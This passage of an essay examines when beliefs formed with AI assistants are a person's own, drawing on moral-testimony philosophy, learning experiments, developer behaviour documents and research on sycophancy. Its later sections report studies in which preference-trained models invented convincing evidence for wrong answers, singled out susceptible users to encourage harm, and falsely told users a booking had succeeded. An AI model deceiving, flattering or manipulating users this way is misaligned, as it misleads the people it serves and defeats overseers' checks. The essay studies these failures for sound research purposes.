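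Hills's own answer is about acting for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not because of what makes it right. He also wouldn't know what to do in a new situation if his adviser were away. Nobody can give him understanding the way the clerk gives a departure time, because he has to develop the abilities it requires through practice.

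Hills thinks trusting moral testimony usually falls short of an ideal but is still the best option for some people. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing its subtler forms. Jones thinks he should accept the judgment of women who are better at it, even when he can't see their reasons.

Other philosophers doubt that morality is special here. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath describes a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is immoral because his wife says so. This seems odd, but it wouldn't be odd for him to turn left because she says to and has a better sense of direction. Still, McGrath thinks moral deference is no more problematic in principle than deference to a physicist. If there are correct answers to moral questions, some people are presumably better at finding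 them, though these people are especially hard to identify.

McGrath also points out that deference can seem odd when the subject isn't moral. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to take the other's word about the weather. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a similar explanation, that people distrust moral deference because it looks like deference to an equal. Paulina Sliwa, whom Hills discusses, adds that many of the standard examples involve controversial questions, and that a reliable adviser on a controversial question would be hard to find whatever the subject.

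Hills replies that Dana doesn't need an expert on all of morality, only someone who is right about the question at hand. And if moral disagreement is a reason to distrust other people's judgment, it is equally a reason for Dana to distrust her own, so it can't explain why she should make up her own mind rather than suspend judgment. This reply is convincing, but doubt about expertise probably still accounts for much of the unease about moral advice from an AI system. Dana could check how often an assistant has been right about bus timetables, but she can't do the same for its judgments about what families owe one another, because there are no published answers to compare them with.

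### Do people respond to the reasons an AI gives?

An assistant rarely offers pure moral testimony, because it usually gives reasons unprompted, but users may not be responding to those reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice about everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In one study, a language model gave participants good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. In another study, the model's earlier performance made no difference to how far people followed its advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of moral advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

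The result about reasons may have another explanation. Most people can think of a reason to pick up litter, so a bare recommendation might prompt them to supply their own. But in the research on conspiracy theories, participants could hardly have supplied the evidence themselves, and the effect largely disappeared when the model's arguments contained no facts. Even so, developers can't assume that an assistant has helped someone understand a moral question just because its answer contains a good explanation and the person now agrees with it.

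### What a society loses through deference

Hazlett argues in *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue* that thinking for oneself benefits other people. One of his arguments is that, by the Condorcet jury theorem, elections become less reliable when voters take their beliefs from one another.

This argument doesn't apply to advice from someone who has no vote, as long as voters don't follow it blindly, but Hazlett's other argument does. In the imaginary city-state of Testimonia, an all-knowing and honest benefactor answers every question, and the citizens believe whatever she tells them. They never vote based on a false belief, but Hazlett considers their elections a sham because the benefactor decides every outcome. The citizens don't disagree or work out arguments for their choices. A town whose residents all adopted an excellent assistant's view of school hours would have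 the same problem.

In *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*, Hazlett uses a related idea to explain why moral deference seems worse than other kinds. He imagines people who defer to experts about morality, art and religion just as we might defer to a friend about who won the 1994 World Cup. When they disagree about a war, they argue about who the experts are and never about the war itself. Hazlett thinks this would be a loss because people's moral views are part of who they are, which is seldom true of their beliefs about sports trivia. One person's deference does little harm, but like littering, it becomes harmful when many people do it.

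These arguments give Dana a civic reason to think about school hours before writing to the board, but they don't show that a belief she took on trust isn't hers. Hazlett also denies that trust and understanding compete. Someone who reads that one of Saturn's moons has deep grooves may start wondering what made them, and Dana could likewise accept a moral claim first and work out the reasons later. But if an assistant immediately gives her a finished explanation, she may have nothing left to wonder about.

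### Why a novice should bother

On factual questions, it can seem pointless for Dana to think for herself. Matheson considers a novice who can identify the experts and find out what they believe. This novice will nearly always be more likely to reach the truth by accepting the experts' view than by working out the answer herself. Matheson compares her to an amateur baker who wants a perfect dessert when Martha Stewart is in the kitchen and happy to make it.

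His solution is that she can defer and still think for herself, by accepting the experts' answer and then studying their reasons. This may give her understanding as well as a true belief. He objects to *mere* deference, where she adopts the answer and never looks at the reasons.

Understanding also helps people respond to new evidence. In Matheson's example, Bill believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine. He then hears that a group of studies was badly flawed. If he doesn't know that his source relied on those studies, he can't tell that the news affects his belief. Dana could be in the same position if she read that a well-known sleep study had failed to replicate. Someone who knew the case for later starts would know how much it depended on that study.

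Trying to understand can be worthwhile even when it fails. A student who can't decide what makes someone the same person over time may still learn the main positions and the objections to each. But Matheson doesn't recommend investigating everything. If his partner says she has already fed the dogs, demanding evidence would be insulting. Dana also has limited time, so she has to choose which of her beliefs are worth investigating.

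### The two parts of Dana's belief

Dana can autonomously hold the factual part of her belief, that students would sleep more and get better grades, without understanding why it's true, just as the chemistry student needn't know why ethanol boils at 78 degrees. Understanding would help her revise the belief and notice when it doesn't apply. But requiring it for every factual belief would bring back the unrealistic ideal of self-reliance.

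The value part of Dana's belief is that the gains are worth the lost afternoons. McGrath distinguishes pure from impure deference about moral judgments like this one. Deference is impure when a person accepts someone else's moral judgment because the other person knows more of the nonmoral facts. If the assistant recommends a later start because it knows how many families rely on older children for childcare, Dana is partly deferring to its knowledge of the town. If she knows all the same facts and still adopts its view that sleep matters more, she is deferring to how it weighs them, which is pure moral deference. She would then have difficulty explaining why the gain outweighs the loss, or judging whether it still would if twice as many students had jobs.

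Understanding therefore seems more important for the value part, but it isn't necessary even there. Hazlett describes a soldier who believes he should always obey orders, but is so repelled by an order to join a massacre that he can't carry it out. He may know that joining in would be wrong without being able to explain why. It would be strange to say this conviction wasn't his own. If Dana took the assistant's weighing on trust, she would lack any response of her own to what the families would gain and lose. Understanding is one way to have such a response, and the soldier's revulsion is another.

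Understanding isn't sufficient either. Dana and her cousin Ruth could each master a true but one-sided explanation and pass every test of understanding. The criterion works better if Dana must also understand the best case against her view.

### When an explanation only feels clear

People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In experiments Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated their understanding of devices such as zippers and flush toilets lower after trying to write out how each one worked. A fluent answer from an assistant could make the problem worse, because Dana may find the explanation easy to read and assume she could produce it herself.

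A school experiment shows how much students' performance with an assistant can differ from their performance without one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. A teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practiced it, then took an exam without help. During practice, the researchers gave some classes a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and others a tutor version of it. A third group had only their books and notes.

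| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Students often asked the plain chatbot for the answer. The tutor's instructions were to give hints instead, and they included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. This design seems to have prevented the harm, but the experiment can't show whether the hints or the greater accuracy was responsible. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not clearly improve learning. Students who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

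Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar drawback among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. Its users tended to score better if they had asked it conceptual questions than if they had let it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may simply have been more eager to learn.

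These experiments tested mathematics and programming, where understanding is largely a skill, so the same percentages may not apply to opinions about school hours. But the results do suggest that neither a user's success with an assistant nor her own impression is a good measure of what she understands.

### An assistant that asks questions

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) proposes that assistants help people reach judgments by asking them questions instead of steering them toward a conclusion. Koralus wants people to reach "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which no question from a suitable range would change their judgment. This resembles counterfactual robustness, except that the judgment must survive a change of questions instead of a change of assistant.

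His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student knows the main views and can answer the main objections. The student may end up disagreeing with the tutor and may never learn what the tutor thinks. An AI assistant that worked like this tutor might ask Dana who would look after younger children in the afternoon, or whether she would still want the change if sleep improved but grades didn't. Her answers would help her see what her view depended on.

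Questions can also steer people. Koralus imagines a hurried customer who would normally order fish and vegetables, and would stand by that choice on reflection. A food delivery app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" and she orders something else for fear of missing out. Koralus therefore requires the assistant itself to aim at judgments that survive questioning. That aim is hard to verify from outside, because a leading question and a helpful one can look the same.

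He also wants users to choose communities whose shared sense of what is worth asking would guide their assistants. If Dana chose a group campaigning for later starts, its questions might never mention the teenager with the supermarket job. Koralus objects to personalized nudges partly because it is hard to hold anyone to account for them when everyone sees different ones. The same objection applies to personalized questions.

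Questioning also takes time. Koralus warns that unlimited questions would lead to skepticism and indecision, so he asks only that people respond to important questions when they arise, and that assistants keep the mental effort low. He doesn't measure how much effort people would accept. If Dana consults her assistant ten times a day and each exchange takes five minutes longer, she will lose 50 minutes a day and probably switch to an assistant that just answers. It makes more sense to reserve questioning for cases like her letter to the school board, where her value judgment affects other people, and to let her decline it.

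### Testing people later, without the assistant

To train an assistant to promote understanding, developers would need a signal that ratings don't provide. The most direct one is how well people do later on their own. A month after the conversation, developers could ask Dana to explain the case for a later start, apply it to seven-year-olds, and work out what follows if the buses can't run later. They would then reward the version of the assistant that produced the best results. Graders would have no correct answer to check the value part against, but they could check whether she can state the strongest opposing case and whether her judgment responds to changed facts. They shouldn't grade her conclusion, or the assistant would learn to persuade people of the graders' views.

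Such a signal is expensive because people differ so much. Suppose 50% of the users of one version pass the test and 55% of the users of another do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, developers would need about 1,560 people in each group. If 40% of participants never came back for the test, developers would have to recruit about 5,200 in total. At $5 a person, one comparison between two versions would cost up to $26,000, while a rater can compare two answers in about a minute.

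It is also slow, because with a month between conversation and test, ten rounds of training would take most of a year. And a score wouldn't show which of the assistant's replies had helped, or whether Dana had learned the explanation from a neighbor in the meantime.

Developers could speed this up by training a reward model to predict later test scores from the text of a conversation. But the reward model might learn that people who restate an explanation in the chat tend to do well. The assistant could then earn high scores by getting Dana to repeat its sentences, whether or not she understood them. To catch this, developers would have to keep giving some users the delayed test, with new cases each time so that the assistant couldn't coach people on the questions.

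## What AI developers say they want to protect, and what is measured

Developers would pay for a delayed test only if they wanted their assistants to leave people with beliefs of their own. Several have published documents about how their models should behave, in which they say they want something like this. These documents have practical effects because developers also use written principles in training. But the documents mostly describe the assistant's behavior, while a criterion of autonomy has to apply to the person using it.

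### Reliance the user would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. It accepts any reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection", for example when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if they have said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

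This applies the criterion of reflective endorsement to a habit of relying on Claude rather than to a belief. Dana might endorse her habit of asking an assistant about research and still hold a belief about the school day that isn't her own. The constitution also doesn't specify how much she would have to know about the habit when she reflects on it. Claude would have to guess from the conversation whether she would endorse it, which is easier with code than with opinions, since people rarely say they want to think something through for themselves.

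The constitution also covers beliefs directly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence and argument, and with appeals to emotion or self-interest if these are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. In effect, this prohibits bypassing a person's reasoning, and it would rule out flattering Dana into agreement. It is less clear whether it would rule out giving her twenty true claims in nine minutes, all supporting one side and too many for her to check.

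Under another provision, Claude should treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is a good test for deliberate manipulation, but a model can only disclose influence that it can detect. Suppose an accident of training leads an assistant to list sleep first whenever anyone asks about school hours. It might not know that the order affects people, or it might be comfortable disclosing the order. Disclosure may not help Dana much either, since warnings did not protect the people who used slanted autocomplete.

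Askell and colleagues also compare Claude to a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can properly trust without checking everything. They add that the source must be reliable and that people's trust must be sensitive to its reliability. The second requirement is close to the criterion of sensitivity to sources. They don't specify how a user would notice that Claude had become less reliable about education research, or whether it is enough for an auditor to notice on her behalf.

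The constitution lists "autonomy" among the parts of helpfulness in a narrower sense, as a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude considers unwise, Claude can object but should try to do it her way. School hours are only partly within Dana's purview, because they also affect other families. Respecting her choices therefore doesn't settle how hard an assistant should press her to consider those families before it drafts her letter.

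The companies that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can restrict what it discusses. In one example from the constitution, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude complies because the airline probably has a legitimate reason. A customer who asks about the weather is told that Claude can't discuss it, so she knows to look elsewhere. An operator could restrict a topic that matters to Dana in the same way, and she might not notice unless she thought to ask about it.

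### OpenAI's default of objectivity

OpenAI calls its public description of intended model behavior the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, in which a principle called "Seek the truth together" compared the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own best decisions and doesn't steer them with an agenda. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, dated October 29, 2026, which the company reorganized around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

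This goes further than leaving people alone, and "understand" suggests the last of the five candidate criteria. But an assistant could strengthen Dana's ability to choose by teaching her the arguments, or by giving her a reliable answer quickly so she has time to think about something else. These methods would leave her with different beliefs, and a general instruction to support her agency doesn't favor either.

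*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that deals more directly with endorsement. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email they might later regret, GPT can point this out. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what a user really wants is substituting its own judgment for the user's.

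This solves a problem that the constitution's wording leaves open. An assistant could predict that Dana would endorse a later start after reflection, but only her own reflection could make the belief hers. Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant would mention the teenager with the supermarket shift and then wait for Dana's answer. It would still have to choose which overlooked consequences to mention, which is a form of curation. If it reminded her about bus costs but left out the supermarket shift, it would both support her reflection and narrow it.

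Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already support the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems open to this objection, because almost everyone agrees it is wise to wait before sending one. Dana's letter is calm and polite, and she is unlikely to regret it, so an assistant trained only on angry emails might treat her request as needing no reflection.

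Having no agenda is also a weaker requirement than having no slant, because a model can have a slant that nobody intended. Even the neutral model in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues moved people in a liberal direction on some topics. Objectivity also doesn't always require balance. If the large studies agree that students sleep longer, giving equal time to the opposite view would mislead Dana about the evidence. But she does need to hear both sides on whether the extra sleep is worth the lost afternoons. An assistant therefore has to separate the factual part of a question from the value part to determine what objectivity requires.

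Many of these provisions are only defaults. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, users or developers can override some of them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the Spec as its formal framework for model behavior, and it has promised not to use hidden instructions in its own products to compromise objectivity. This promise protects ChatGPT's users from one kind of agenda, but it does less for someone using another company's school-advice app, because that company may have its own views about school hours.

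Two smaller changes would help people judge their source. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Suppose Dana asks why later starts always reduce traffic accidents. An assistant that questions the word "always" gives her evidence that doesn't simply reflect her guess. If it adds that it couldn't find data from her county, she also learns something about how far to trust it.

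OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. On the day the Spec came out, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 to be less flattering for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records. Developers can check fairly easily whether a model now gives fewer compliments, but much less easily whether its users have come to rely more on their own judgment.

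### Trustworthy assistants and long-term goals

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more detailed framework, though as research and not as a company commitment. They argue that an AI system is epistemically trustworthy if it is competent, falsifiable and virtuous.

Competence includes distinguishing established fact, inference, opinion and speculation, and explaining why a debate exists. An assistant that met this standard might tell Dana that the finding about sleep is firm, that the finding about grades is less firm, and that its recommendation is an opinion. She would then know which part of the answer she still had to think about.

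Marchal and colleagues use "falsifiability" to mean that an assistant should present a claim so that other people could show it to be wrong. The assistant should be able to say what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting findings, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. If the assistant had told Dana that its claim about grades depended on two large studies, she would know to reconsider the claim when one failed to replicate.

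An explanation helps in this way only if it is accurate. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning can be a rationalization of an answer it reached another way. Dana might carefully examine the two studies her assistant named when its answer depended on how often the claim appeared in its training data. She would be responding to evidence about school hours, but not to the real basis of the assistant's confidence.

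The virtues are truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge, and a disposition to revise beliefs in light of evidence. Like competence and falsifiability, these are properties of the source. Dana could have a source with all of them and still copy its conclusion without reading the rest of the answer. Marchal and colleagues therefore also require an assistant to serve a person's long-term epistemic goals, which may include keeping her ability to think independently. For example, if she shares her notes, the assistant could ask what she thinks of their structure instead of offering to turn them into a finished essay.

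They include the condition "if the user so wishes", which brings back the problem of whose wishes count. Dana wants the essay the evening before the letter is due, but over the course of a year she may also want to become a better writer. The framework describes this conflict but doesn't provide a way to resolve it.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict between critical thought and immediate helpfulness has a commercial side. An assistant that encourages critical thinking may bring up minority views that users find irrelevant or pedantic, so more responsible behavior can leave them less satisfied. They also describe someone who is curious about the theory that the earth is flat. A full, nonjudgmental account would satisfy his curiosity but might make the theory look more respectable than it is. They suggest a compromise in which the assistant always meets a fixed minimum,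 such as refusing to incite violence, adds important context by default, and lets the user control the rest.

That seems a sensible arrangement for an adult who knows what she is turning off. It will probably be least useful to the people who need it most, because someone who is already certain has the strongest motive to switch off the context. More explanation doesn't always help either. Marchal and colleagues cite research suggesting that people given a complex explanation may ignore it, or may trust the system more simply because it gave one.

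### Scoring an assistant's replies

One way to measure whether an assistant supports autonomy is to grade what it writes. Marchal and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether it identified and respectfully challenged a hidden assumption in the user's question. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built a test of this general kind, *HumanAgencyBench*. It scores assistants on six kinds of behavior:

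- asking clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Language models simulate the users' messages and grade the replies, so the test is easy to repeat whenever a new model comes out. Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for human agency overall, with large differences between developers and between the six behaviors. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better. The models tested are now old, so the ranking is probably a poor guide to current ones.

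The split result for Anthropic has more lasting value because it shows how a single score for agency can mislead. An assistant might get a high total by asking good questions and correcting errors, even while it presses its own values on people. Such an assistant might serve Dana well on the factual part of her belief but could be the worst one available for the value part. To protect her judgment about lost afternoons, a developer would have to look at the separate score for how the assistant handles people's values.

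*HumanAgencyBench* measures only the assistant's conduct. A simulated Dana has no beliefs whose autonomy could be assessed. The assistant earns credit for encouraging her to read a study, whether or not a real person would open the link. The same reply can also affect people differently, just as the same Grammarly correction leaves an editor in control and a child dependent. Because the grader is also a language model, it may fail to detect a slant it shares with the assistant.

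### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Real conversations also contain some evidence about the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using automated methods designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for "situational disempowerment potential", the risk that an interaction would distort a person's picture of reality, lead her to value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or lead her to act against her own values. The table below gives their rates for severe cases, with invented examples from Dana's town.

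| Kind of risk | What it might look like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted picture of reality | The assistant confirms a parent's groundless suspicion that the school board is plotting against him | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Inauthentic value judgment | It declares that parents who oppose the change are selfish, and the user adopts this verdict | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action against one's values | It writes a cruel letter to a neighbor, and the user sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

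Mild forms were much more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. Rates were also higher in personal subjects such as relationships. Although severe forms were rarer, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 77,000 severe cases of the first kind daily.

Rates this low are very sensitive to classification errors. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the cases in the first row. Any severe cases it missed would lower the estimate. So the figures are better treated as rough estimates.

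Of these measures, the one for the second kind of risk comes closest to testing whether a belief is the person's own. But it measures only the potential for harm. A transcript can show that the assistant gave a verdict and the user accepted it, but not whether she had already reached that verdict herself or later changed her mind. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted and she had sent, but those signs appear only if the user comes back and mentions them.

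Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than usual. Approval was lower than usual when there were signs that users had gone on to act on an inauthentic value judgment or against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted a false picture of reality and acted on it still rated their conversations favorably.

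This pattern makes sense because someone who sends a cruel letter may see the consequences within a day, while someone who holds a false belief thinks it is true and may be grateful to the assistant for it. Only some users rate conversations, so the result may not hold for everyone, but it gives developers a reason to doubt that satisfied users are governing their own beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also report that disempowerment potential became more common over time, but they couldn't establish why. The models may have changed, or people may have become more willing to bring them personal problems.

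Dana's conversation would probably have looked harmless, or at most mildly worrying. She asked ordinary questions, and the assistant answered politely and helped her with a letter she was glad to send. Most of the reasons to doubt that her belief is her own are outside the transcript. Her feed had already shown her a one-sided sample of stories, and Ruth's assistant would have led her to the opposite view. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't detect either.

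### Measuring the user's belief

Other researchers do ask people what they believe. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India interact with a language model about public policy, finance or health. They measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and behavior changed. The model could manipulate when prompted to, and could change what people believed and did. But how often it used these techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was.

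This finding is a problem for any measure based on conduct alone. A developer could halve the number of manipulative sentences without halving the assistant's influence on users, perhaps because one well-placed appeal to fear sways users more than ten clumsy ones, or because much of the persuasion comes from the apparent evidence. An assistant might also use a manipulative technique often and have no effect.

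Measuring beliefs, by contrast, shows how much they changed but not why. Two people could give identical ratings before and after, each moving ten points toward supporting a later start, even though one had read about a large study and understood it while the other felt guilty after the assistant implied that good parents want their children to sleep. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to find out what caused the change, for example by removing the guilt-inducing sentence for some participants and the study for others.

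Dependence is even harder to measure because it develops slowly. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, though people who were already lonely may have used it more. Four weeks is long for such an experiment, but Marchal and colleagues warn that the loss of thinking skills may take years to appear, by which time the models studied will be obsolete. Another limitation is that the trial's questionnaires were about feelings, so they could miss someone who has lost a skill by relying on a tool she feels no attachment to.

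## Training a model on what users endorse

Questionnaires and trials assess a model that developers have already built. When developers train a model, the easiest scores to collect come from the user's approval. If a belief is Dana's own when she stands by it, then an assistant that earns her approval might seem to leave her with beliefs of her own.

### What a rating records

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, which users give to only about one reply in a thousand. At that rate, if Dana's assistant sent her thirty replies about the school day, she would have about a 3% chance of giving any of them a heart. The reward model therefore has to predict what she would like from what other people liked. Han and colleagues chose hearts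 partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

They then trained assistants on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, the assistant trained with the largest weight on hearts received them 28% more often, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Its tone also became bubblier, and too much of this training could make a model end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

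Informed endorsement requires Dana to have thought about school hours since reading the draft letter, and to know that the assistant never mentioned the teenager with the supermarket shift. A heart on the draft would show only that she liked it. A star rating at the end of the chat has the same problem, because she gives it right after reading the assistant's arguments, before she has had time to hear any others.

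### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not estimate how much the ratings alone contributed.

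OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The other automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well. The trial was a poor check on the training because thumbs ratings were among the things it measured. If a model has learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people, it will look better on a test that counts thumbs-ups. The favorable ratings that users gave to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

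In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Users can notice flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied errors that are harder to spot. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training based on people's ratings.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, they had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

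| Task and training reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers they accepted before training | Wrong answers they accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

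The share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators were making an effort, since they earned more for correct judgments and used the full three minutes on the reading questions. But the trained model had become better at inventing plausible evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than the training method.

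These evaluators accepted wrong answers after some thought, with the relevant passage in front of them. Dana has more time than they did, but only the evidence that her feed and assistant selected.

### Learning which users to mislead

Training on user ratings can also teach a model to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers had some of these users rate the chatbot highly when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

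Developers could easily miss this. A developer who read twenty random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in one it changed the form of the deception. An assistant that couldn't complete a flight booking had learned to tell users, falsely, that the booking had gone through. With the filter in place, it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

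Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, the experiment can't show how many real people reward a chatbot for harming them. It does show that an assistant can support most people's judgment, undermine a few people's, and still get a high average rating.

### What later research found

The models in both 2024 experiments were small and are now old, but later work has explained more of the mechanism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of preference training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favors high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and every answer that agrees scores one point higher than every answer that corrects her. After training,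 the model will agree 73% of the time if β = 1, and 88% if β = 2. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, β = 1 would raise this to just 2.7%. The same training therefore increases sycophancy much less when the model already corrects the mistake almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Selecting high-scoring answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. So preference training increases sycophancy on a substantial minority of questions.

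Human raters seem to have only a weak preference for agreement overall. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found the largest average preference in a collection of ratings by paid crowdworkers, who preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The rest were ties. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

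The results also depended on who was rating and what they were asked to do. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Annotators from five countries, recruited for a project on differing values, slightly favored the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and questions more carefully, but these raters still judged replies as soon as they had read them.

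### Asking again once the user knows more

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating later. In their main example, a shopper needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot because only it can see the specifications of the three televisions on offer. If she rates the chatbot as soon as she has decided what to buy, it can earn a high rating by claiming that every television has 8K. In hindsight simulation, another model first simulates what would happen next, including whether the television she chose has the feature she needs. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving the rating used in training. During training, language models played both the shopper and the evaluator.

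The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' wish to return the product | 64% | 23% |

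The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading people.

Hindsight simulation also doesn't require very accurate predictions. In one comparison, Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own underlying model to predict the outcomes. It was less accurate than a larger model, but training still greatly reduced the harm to shoppers. Exaggerating can raise a shopper's hopes, but it doesn't change the outcome the evaluator sees, so training doesn't reward it.

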